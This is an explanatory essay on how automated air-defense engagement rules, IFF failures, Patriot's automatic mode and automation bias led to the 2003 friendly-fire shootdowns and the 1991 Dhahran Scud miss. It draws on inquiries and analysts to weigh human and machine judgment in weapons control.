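# What failures of automated engagement rules teach about AI-operated defense

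## How an automated air defense decides to fire

An air defense is a set of radars, computers, launchers and crews that finds aircraft and missiles and shoots down the hostile ones. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces operate one. As aircraft and missiles grew faster, crews had less time to work out where to aim, so designers moved more of the work into software. The software and the crews' orders contain engagement rules, which are conditions set in advance under which the defense may or will fire. Some of these rules have led to friendly fire, or fratricide, in which a force attacks its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing their crews.

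Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A battery has a radar, a control station where the crew sits, and several launchers. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems.

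### One contact, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an air defense battery guards a port. A returning friendly jet loses all electrical power, which disables its radio and its transponder, the device that answers coded radio challenges. The pilot drops below the cloud to see the ground and heads for the nearest runway, which is beside the port. She is 25 kilometers away at an altitude of 100 meters, flying at 800 kilometers an hour, and will reach the port in a little under two minutes.

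The radar first detects a jet by sending out pulses and picking up their echoes. A single echo could be a bird or a burst of interference, so it has to become a track. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's shared doctrine for the American armed forces, defines a track as "a digital representation of an object" and requires a computer or an operator to evaluate the raw detections before one exists. Once the computer has linked several echoes, it can calculate the height, speed and heading of whatever produced them.

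Next, the software classifies the object by comparing its track with classification criteria, the measured features it uses to label an object a missile, an aircraft or something else. Suppose this battery's criteria for a cruise missile (an engine-powered missile that flies much like a small pilotless plane) are a height below 150 meters, a speed between 700 and 1,000 kilometers an hour, a steady heading toward a defended place, and no reply to a radio challenge. The jet meets all four, so the software labels it a cruise missile on the screen.

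Identification is a separate step that determines whose object it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish two methods. Positive identification relies on physical evidence: someone sees the aircraft, it answers a coded challenge, or a radar contact matches an authenticated voice report of its position. Procedural identification relies on behavior. Friendly aircraft are ordered to keep to certain corridors, heights and times, so a defense presumes that an aircraft doing so is friendly, and may presume that one breaking these rules is hostile if nothing else identifies it. The jet, well off its planned route, passes neither test. Patriot and some other weapons can also identify objects automatically. This saves time in a crowded sky, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or a hostile aircraft being labeled friendly.

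### Identification friend or foe

The coded challenge is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A transmitter at the battery sends the challenge, and a friendly transponder loaded with the right key sends back the answer. Secure military versions encrypt the exchange. Mode 4 was the standard secure version in 2003, and NATO has since made its successor, Mode 5, the standard for entering a theater of operations.

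A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that a transponder with the current key is at roughly the bearing and distance the reply came from. It is somewhat weaker evidence of any one track's identity, since two aircraft may be flying close together. Some defenses also apply one aircraft's identity to others that appear to be flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs note that this raises the risk of both shooting at friendly aircraft and sparing enemy ones.

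A missing reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query is much weaker evidence than a valid reply. The aircraft's transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off or loaded an expired key, or the battery's own equipment may be faulty. Airliners don't carry military IFF modes, and many small friendly drones carry no IFF at all and look identical to hostile ones. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a guide for the four larger US services published three months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, already covered situations that could hinder Mode 4, the encrypted military mode.

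When hostile aircraft are rare, most aircraft that fail to answer an identification query may be friendly, even if nearly all friendly transponders work. Suppose that 200 friendly aircraft and one hostile one cross a battery's sky in a day, that 98 percent of the friendly ones answer correctly, and that the hostile one never does. Four friendly aircraft and one hostile one are then silent, so a silent contact has a one in five chance of being hostile. In general, with *h* hostile objects that never answer and *f* friendly ones of which a share *q* fail to, the chance is *h* / (*h* + *fq*). With fifty hostile missiles and the same friendly traffic, it would be about 93 percent.

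### The decision, and the last chance to stop

American doctrine separates permission to prepare a shot from permission to take it. The level of command that holds the second, called engagement authority, depends on the target. Commanders normally keep decisions about enemy aircraft at a sector headquarters or higher. They pass decisions about cruise missiles and drones down to short-range units, and decisions about ballistic missiles down to the units that fire the larger interceptors.

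The label that the software assigns can therefore change who decides whether to fire. A crew with delegated authority can fire at a target labeled "cruise missile" without asking anyone. If the software had labeled the jet an unknown aircraft, the crew would have had to ask a headquarters, where someone might have known that a jet was overdue.

Suppose the system fires at an aircraft whose pilot has no radio, and the crew can abort the interceptor in flight, as a Patriot operator can. An interceptor averaging one kilometer a second reaches a target 15 kilometers away in 15 seconds. The abort switch helps only if someone learns something new in that time, and the pilot can't radio the crew to tell them anything.

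### Three things called rules

People often say that "the rules" failed in such an accident, or that the crew broke them, but "the rules" can mean three different things. Engineers write the classification criteria into the software. Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when a force may fire. Once it may fire, firing doctrine covers how many interceptors to launch at each target, which unit should shoot, and how to ration the stock. For example, a crew may launch two interceptors at once if it doesn't have time to fire one, look at the result and fire again.

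Military manuals add finer controls. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) lists weapon control status (a setting that tightens or loosens permission to fire across a whole force) and self-defense criteria alongside the rules of engagement. Under the manual, a battery assigned purely to missile defense may engage aircraft only when higher authority directs it to. That restriction protects a friendly pilot only as long as the software classifies her plane as an aircraft rather than a missile. Even under a general order to hold fire, a crew that believes a missile is coming at it may shoot, because the U.S. Air Force treats the right of self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures.

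At the port, the friendly pilot was killed even though the people and the software all followed their rules. The software applied its four criteria correctly. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at cruise missiles without asking permission, and the firing doctrine called for two interceptors at once against a low, close target.

Part of the problem was that the criteria counted a low approach, a strange route and a missing reply as separate pieces of evidence. Together they would be strong evidence of a threat if each had its own cause, but a single electrical failure produced all three and also prevented the radio call that would have explained them. The people who wrote the criteria had not considered a fault that could make a friendly jet fly like a missile. Removing the criteria would not solve the problem, because a real cruise missile would have looked the same.

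### Who has to act: the firing modes

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Identification is set to automatic or manual separately (U.S. Army, 2016). A battery can therefore identify targets automatically but require a person to authorize each shot, and that person may be approving an identification he or she had no part in making.

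The case for automatic mode rests on ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early and then coast to the target. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile with a range *R* of 300 kilometers stays up for about √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, or roughly four minutes. It arrives at about 1.7 kilometers a second. If the radar detects it 100 kilometers away and the interceptor must meet it 20 kilometers out, the missile covers the 80 kilometers between in 47 seconds. An interceptor averaging one kilometer a second needs 20 of those seconds to reach it, leaving 27 to form a track, classify it, identify it, choose a launcher and authorize the shot, possibly for several missiles at once. Hawley concludes that the process is too complex and too short for people to take part in each step, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried.

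The same argument is much weaker for aircraft, which are usually slower than missiles and fly in the same airspace as friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies for the Army supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable for using Patriot against aircraft. Using automatic mode for missiles and semi-automatic mode for everything else would require each target to be labeled correctly, and the label was wrong at the port.

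In automatic mode, the machine does the task while the crew monitors it and intervenes when needed, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, describe five levels of human control. At the highest level, people deliberate about each target before attacking. At the next, they choose from a list the program suggests, then at lower levels they approve a target the program has picked or have only a limited time to veto an attack. At the lowest level, the program attacks without them. Bode and Watts, who favor a treaty on autonomous weapons and published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, argue that approval can become no more than a veto in practice when the system runs at machine speed. Hawley, who writes from inside the Army and supports highly automated defenses where the threat requires them, similarly complains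 that a person's mere presence at the console can be enough to meet the official requirement for "positive human control".

Outsiders can rarely check where a given battery falls on this scale. When Watts and Bode (2021) surveyed 28 systems for their *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, they found that many technical capabilities were secret, and they could not be certain which rules of engagement the crews worked under.

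### Unforeseen cases and broad judgment

The dead pilot is the victim of an unforeseen case, meaning a situation that the people who wrote a rule did not consider and that the rule gets wrong. A new kind of aircraft does not count if the software happens to label it correctly, since no harm results. Some wrong verdicts are foreseen, because somebody considered the risk and accepted it. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander facing a mass attack may settle for less certain identification, and so for more friendly fire, to keep a missile from getting through.

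An unforeseen case also differs from a broken part in the defense and from an operator's slip. A part is broken when it stops doing what its designers specified, as when a radar reports an object that is not there. A slip is an action the operator did not intend, such as pressing the wrong key. The rule was at fault if the battery would still have shot down the jet had all its own equipment worked to specification and everyone followed procedure. Real accidents seldom fit only one of these categories. The trouble at the port did start with a broken part, but that part was on the jet, and it mattered because it created a situation for which the battery had no correct rule.

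Engineers call a system brittle when it performs reliably on expected cases but fails suddenly on unusual or ambiguous ones. Hawley called Patriot's engagement software brittle. Its automatic mode borrowed its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and harder to interpret. Hawley adds that crews can also be brittle if their training consists of rote drills.

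What would have saved the pilot is a capacity that may be called broad judgment, and it has four parts:

- Noticing novelty: seeing that this contact fits the criteria for a missile but sits oddly with the rest of the picture.
- Using outside context: bringing in facts that the criteria omit, such as the runway beside the port and the jet that has not come home.
- Choosing a safe action. Holding fire is not automatically safe, since a real missile would kill people in the port. The crew might call the airfield, ask for another radar's view, or set a last distance at which it must shoot.
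- Resisting deception. An enemy who learns that the battery spares silent jets near the runway will send a missile along that path.

This definition does not require a decision-maker to be human or generally intelligent. A tired crew that has never practiced an odd case may lack all four abilities, and a narrow program that only flags unusual tracks would have part of the first. Whether people or machines have all four in the time available is an empirical question.

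The source of the criteria also matters. When an engineer writes them by hand, choosing the features and thresholds, anyone with access can read them and look for gaps. In a machine-learning system, a training program adjusts many numerical settings until the outputs match a large set of labeled examples. The system can learn combinations of features that no engineer would have thought of, but its criteria may not be readable, and it has gaps wherever there were too few examples. If nobody recorded a powerless jet flying home under cloud, the learned criteria may do no better with it than the written ones. Some military users keep AI at a distance from the decision to fire for now. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, the American counter-drone handbook does not treat AI as a system that decides what to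 engage.

A defense could avoid every accident like the one at the port by never firing, or stop more missiles by firing at everything that fails to answer. Evidence for adding a crew, a learned system or both to fixed rules must therefore show that the addition recognizes unforeseen cases in the seconds available and handles them better than the rules would, without letting more real attacks through.

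## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army deployed Patriot to the 2003 war in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews were not assigned to defend against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the U.S. Secretary of Defense independent advice. But they could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own transmissions. American crews made 11 engagements, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent. These counts come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley wrote of "11 ballistic missile engagements", two of them friendly fire, but this looks like loose wording, since the Defense Science Board also counted nine missiles.

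The careful count of eleven engagements may be one short. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), an article from the military news site Defense Tech, quotes a battle log from the third day of the war in which a battery automatically engaged a false track: "Missile fired before they could override." Unless that battery belonged to an ally, this was a twelfth engagement. It happened about 12 hours before a Patriot killed the crew of a British Tornado.

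### The Tornado

The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The interceptor struck it at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, at 17,938 feet, when the pilot had just begun his descent. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly. The main public source on the loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a short summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

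The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. The software assigned that label by flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its airfield met them. The crew's equipment sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement for self-defense against such missiles allowed, and the board accepted that they had complied with those rules.

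The case closely resembles that of the hypothetical jet at the port, except that the jet's pilot knew she had lost electrical power. Main and Williams almost certainly did not know that their transponder was silent. A ground crew had checked its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and investigators later learned that some such failures might not show up in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew who believed that theirs was working would have had no reason to use them.

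The coalition's aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes would have made no difference if the fault in the jet silenced its entire transponder, because the jet could not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either. The published summary gives too little detail about the fault to tell whether it did.

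The codes were probably missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery, and had no data link to give them a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that such a picture would have made them more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. McCarthy (2013) reanalyzed the published findings in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, without adding new facts about the night. He points out that the battery had come to depend on Mode 4 alone to identify an aircraft.

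The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley put the time at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time available and the time the crew took, but neither account includes a timeline that would show this. The difference matters because the label was wrong only for a short stretch of the descent, and the RAF board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed.

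Nothing on the screen showed the crew that the anti-radiation missile label was wrong. A real missile of that type would have been heading for their own radar, and a crew that waited every time it saw that label would sometimes wait too long. They needed a reason to doubt this particular label, but the Army had trained them to recognize generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or to the weapons Iraq had.

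Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the paper that almost by definition any aircraft in the sky was American or British. This was clearer in April than on the third night of the war, but the board similarly argued that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

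The planners had considered a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. But they had not provided for one whose crew thought the transponder was working, and whose approved approach the software would classify as an attack on a battery that was cut off from the network. The board added that whoever wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their interceptors were likely to fly.

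### Between the two losses

On March 24, a day after a Patriot crew mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and killed the two airmen aboard, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, the Associated Press reported. He apparently took the battery for an Iraqi one. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a July 2003 article in Government Executive, adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover and left the system to run automatically, and that the system had misidentified the jet as hostile.

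After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode in case of a ballistic missile, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing.

The new practice was a sensible but indirect safeguard. An automatic shot required a track that the software had labeled a missile, a battery in automatic mode and a launcher at ready. The practice removed only the last of these conditions. When the other two were met, returning the launcher to ready therefore had the same effect as a firing command, though the word "ready" didn't make that clear.

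### The F/A-18

On April 2, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

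The director meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. He either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that destroys a target by colliding with it and carries its own radar seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found White's jet. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

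U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. As the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarized it, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command center, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Because each report seemed to confirm the others, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the center ordered a launch. Central Command did not explain how anyone had mistaken an aircraft's radar profile for that of a much faster missile.

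The two accounts also differ on intent. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to get ready, while Central Command reported that the center believed it had to launch quickly. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as writing that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but their public summary left out which procedures and who violated them. Both accounts could be partly true, because a director may have expected to fire within seconds and still have thought that launching would take one more decision after "ready".

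*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detail about what the crew saw. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for it. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position, and that the track did not resemble the false ones the crew had seen before. An operator could have pressed a tab to see the target's speed, which would have shown whether it was an aircraft or a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

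About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile too. That crew had more time because they were farther back. According to Riggs, they had orders to launch, but their officers held off to look at the flight data. The next day, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot White down. It had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

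If these reports are accurate, they are the closest thing in the 2003 record to a comparison between crews. The crews had the same kind of equipment and saw the same false label, but they differed in how much time they had and how suspicious they were. The comparison is badly flawed. The crew that held fire the following day had already learned from a death to distrust their screen, and if one of the 15 missiles had been real, they might have ignored it too.

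### Where a false missile could come from

This battalion already knew about false tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs was in its operations center when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, the company that builds Patriot, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice dealing with them.

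Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and a critic of Patriot since the 1991 Gulf War, proposed in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that a radar could mistake echoes of a neighboring radar's pulses for a missile. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Suppose two similar radars in the same operating mode both illuminate one aircraft, and a pulse from the second bounces off it and reaches the first a tenth of a millisecond after the first radar's own echo. The first radar's computer may mistake the late pulse for an echo from another object. A radio wave travels about 30 kilometers in a tenth of a millisecond, and the radar halves that distance to allow for the round trip, so the object appears 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. It also appears higher, because the radar is looking upward. Postol calculated that, with the aircraft at certain heights and the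 radars at certain distances apart, this false object would appear to have the height, speed and rate of descent of a short-range ballistic missile.

The idea would partly reconcile the two accounts of White's death. A ghost of this kind is a false track, as in Hawley's version, but an aircraft produces it and it moves as the aircraft does, so investigators could reasonably have said that crews mistook the jet for a missile. The agreement between the batteries would also be weaker evidence than it seemed, because several pieces of evidence may have had a single cause, as with the silent, low, off-route jet at the port.

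Postol's explanation remains a guess, as the title of his paper indicates. He showed that ghosts could arise, but had no radar recordings to show that one did. Other critics found the conditions he described plausible. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. In the same article, Postol also pointed out that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach aircraft nowhere near their targets' expected paths. He thought a sound homing system would have searched a smaller area.

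### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its logic from Safeguard, whose computer ran the rest of the battle once someone gave it permission to engage. That was reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. In Patriot, the same logic made the mode mostly all or nothing, with few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where an operator can influence an engagement while the machine carries it out. Holding the launchers on standby was an attempt to add such a point without changing the logic.

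When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. From 1988 it upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for any other mode. Hawley was already hearing anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that in September 1992 an Army official acknowledged that electronic noise from American equipment had led Patriots to fire at phantom targets.

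The Army nonetheless came home, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself" about Patriot. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds and eventually reduced the figure to 24, while the director of a congressional study said the best evidence supported between zero and four. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. Over the following years, the Army trained Patriot crews less and assigned less experienced people to them.

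Operational tests repeatedly found classification errors. Hawley reports that developers did not fully fix them in later software and that the crews' training and procedures never covered them. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. IFF had a similar history. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4's poor performance in Iraq was "not exactly a surprise", because many exercises had already shown it, and that its members were puzzled that no one had found the resolve to fix it.

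Information moved no better during the war. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper by the Army's air defense school, lists among its lessons that Patriot units in different countries did not tell one another about the anomalies they were seeing. Riggs cites another Army document, according to which a battery in Jordan had met false missile tracks before the invasion and units in Kuwait never heard about it. The F/A-18 case should therefore be classed differently. The software's designers may not have foreseen false tracks from crowded radars, but many soldiers knew about them by April 2, and that knowledge had not become a rule, a drill or a warning to pilots.

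The crews learned in a culture that, as Hawley describes it, stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The RAF board used nearly the same words, but the British and American investigators shared information, so their findings are not fully independent. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. The air defense school also noted that soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings they loaded into the system at start-up, or how those settings affected the way it fought.

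### From design to accident

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and fall reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people at the base and watching crews train. Vane did not want another dissection of the incidents. He wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where they were almost inevitable, and the causal model that Hawley published is an answer to that question. It runs as follows:

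1. Designers automated tasks without working out which ones would be left to the operators, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
2. The software had faults that the Army did not properly acknowledge, and the Army had what its own board of inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".
3. Together these produced a culture of unwarranted trust in the system.
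4. Training built on routine drills strengthened that trust, and the Army's habit of putting inexperienced people in key positions left few who could question the machine.
5. Crews then relied on the system too much. They monitored it poorly and accepted what it recommended, and the friendly-fire incidents followed.

The operators were last in the chain, and Hawley warns against blaming them too much. They did what the Army had trained them to do. Years earlier, developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had gradually made the decisions that mattered most. Patriot slowly changed from a system that people operated into one that they supervised, but tests and training continued to treat it as one that they operated.

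This model deserves more trust than most models drawn up after an accident, because Hawley had set out the main dangers in his 1992 paper. Such models are usually suspect, since almost any set of background conditions can be arranged to lead up to an accident. An Army investigator who read the paper after the war told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error a badly designed system will produce, not when or how often they will occur. Similar errors in a 2006 operational test also make it hard to believe that the 2003 shootdowns were simply bad luck.

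The same training, software and culture were also present in all nine engagements of real missiles. The model therefore can't explain why two aircraft were shot down while thousands of others flew past safely. It doesn't weight its parts, so nobody could use it to work out whether better training would have helped more than better software.

It also fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown, because its last step depends on automation bias, which means following a machine when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. Such evidence existed in White's case, if Riggs's sources are right that the target's speed was one tab away. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, a failed IFF challenge and no view of the wider sky. Very little in front of them contradicted the software. A more skeptical crew might have waited for the track to change, but out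 of general distrust of the system rather than because of anything they could see about ZG710.

### What each inquiry blamed

Several bodies investigated, and they did not settle on the same causes.

| Investigators | Incident | What they blamed | What they concluded about the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board, as published by the Ministry of Defence | Tornado | Eight factors, including broad criteria, weak rules of engagement, training, missing communications and the jet's IFF fault | The crew complied with their rules |
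| U.S. Central Command, as reported by the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) | Tornado | Failure of the jet's transponder | No negligence |
| U.S. Central Command, as reported by the Washington Post | F/A-18 | Mistaken identification by two batteries and a command center | No disciplinary action |
| Army board, as described by Hawley | Both losses | Rote drills, too little expertise and blind faith in technology | A reprimand for the tactical director |
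| Defense Science Board | All three incidents | Poor Mode 4 performance, weak sharing of the air picture and a largely automatic way of operating | Operators had learned to trust the software |

Central Command and the RAF board hardly differ about the facts of the Tornado shootdown. A working transponder would have prevented the shot, a patient crew probably would have, and narrower criteria might have. When an accident requires several conditions, calling one of them the cause amounts to treating the rest as normal. Central Command took the firing rule as given and treated the silent transponder as the failure. The RAF board asked whether the rule should have been that easy to satisfy. The board's question is more useful to anyone designing a defense, because some transponders will always fail.

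McCarthy makes the general case for this approach, using a method devised by his supervisor at MIT, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Traditional inquiries trace the chain of events back to a broken part or a person's error and stop there. He argues that in a complex system, an accident can come from the way the parts interact even when each is reliable, and that an operator's error usually results from the conditions the operator works in. The Tornado shootdown only partly supports him, since a component did fail. But that failure was fatal because the criteria treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, and because the battery had lost its other sources of information.

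The findings also tended to suit the organizations that made or quoted them. Five of the RAF board's eight factors concern the American battery, though the board also faulted the RAF's own aircraft. Central Command attributed the loss to equipment on the British jet. When MIT Technology Review asked Raytheon about the accidents, the company cited the Defense Science Board's remark that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) opened with nine successful interceptions out of nine and listed improvements without naming a cause for either loss. The Defense Science Board, which spread the blame most widely, also judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". This pattern does not make any of the findings false.

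The sharpest disagreement concerned the tactical director. The Army board held that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The known timing supports Hawley. According to NBC News, Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed that he saw two missiles launch, and less than ten seconds later they had destroyed his aircraft. In that time the director would have had to realize that his order had fired the interceptors, doubt a track that three posts had apparently confirmed, and send the abort.

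### Missing records

The Defense Science Board conceded that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes". According to Riggs, one reason was that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White were working. Soldiers had complained for some time that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Army board's reports and the full version of the Defense Science Board's study are secret. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the public record whether the software mislabeled the F/A-18 or reported a separate object that did not exist, so they do not know which fault to fix.

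When data are scarce, people quickly settle on a simple explanation. Soldiers in Riggs's old battalion first heard that the dead Tornado crew were to blame, and news reports said the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF. In July 2003 Government Executive repeated reports that the jet had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. More than a year after the accident, the RAF board announced that the navigator had not switched off the IFF and that the Tornado, ZG710, had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return.

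Inquiries also start after an aircraft is lost, and no board published a count of the times the software mislabeled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, although the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and there were hundreds of false tracks. Without that count, no one can calculate how often human supervision worked in 2003, or tell whether the crews who fired were less careful than the others or only had less time. A count could start with the battery that spared the other F/A-18, but the public knows of that case only through one reporter's unnamed sources.

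## Automatic defenses used outside the conditions they were designed for

Twelve years before Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets over Iraq, a Patriot battery made the opposite error, which engineers call a miss rather than a false alarm. On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile fell toward Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and the battery guarding the air base there did not fire. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

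The public evidence is much better for Dhahran than for the 2003 losses. The main source is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress. The office's staff examined the tracking software down to selected machine instructions and confirmed the Army's finding that a rounding error in the clock had grown until the radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

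### How the clock error grew

A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look and sets a search window, called a range gate, around that spot. The computer filters out everything outside the window. If the object turns up inside, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

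The prediction depends on the Scud's velocity and the time of the last detection. The computer counted tenths of a second from start-up and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. But bad.technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* points out that one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, because the digits repeat forever. The computer kept only 24 bits, so each tick of the clock lost about 95 billionths of a second.

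Alpha Battery, the unit at the air base, had been running for more than 100 hours:

- 100 hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 ticks.
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds lost.
- 0.343 seconds × 2,000 meters a second ≈ 687 meters.

GAO's published figures for the lost time and how far off the window was imply a speed of 2,000 meters a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 meters a second) that GAO gave for a Scud. At the lower speed, the window would have been off by about 575 meters.

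Two clock readings that are slow by almost the same amount still give a nearly correct interval, so a prediction based on that interval would hardly move. For the window to shift by hundreds of meters, the software must have combined a slow time with one that did not have the same error. GAO's explanation does not identify where this happened, but Israeli crews had recorded the drift itself.

Their data showed that the window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach that limit after about 20 hours, and at 100 hours it was five times the limit.

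### The assumption about running time

The Army designed Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. To avoid detection, a battery was supposed to operate for only a few hours in one place. If it ran for four hours between restarts, its clock would lose about 0.014 seconds, in which time a target at twice the speed of sound flies 9 meters. Alpha Battery ran 25 times as long against a target three times as fast, which made the error about 75 times as large. The rounding was always a defect, but it made almost no difference under the conditions Patriot's designers expected.

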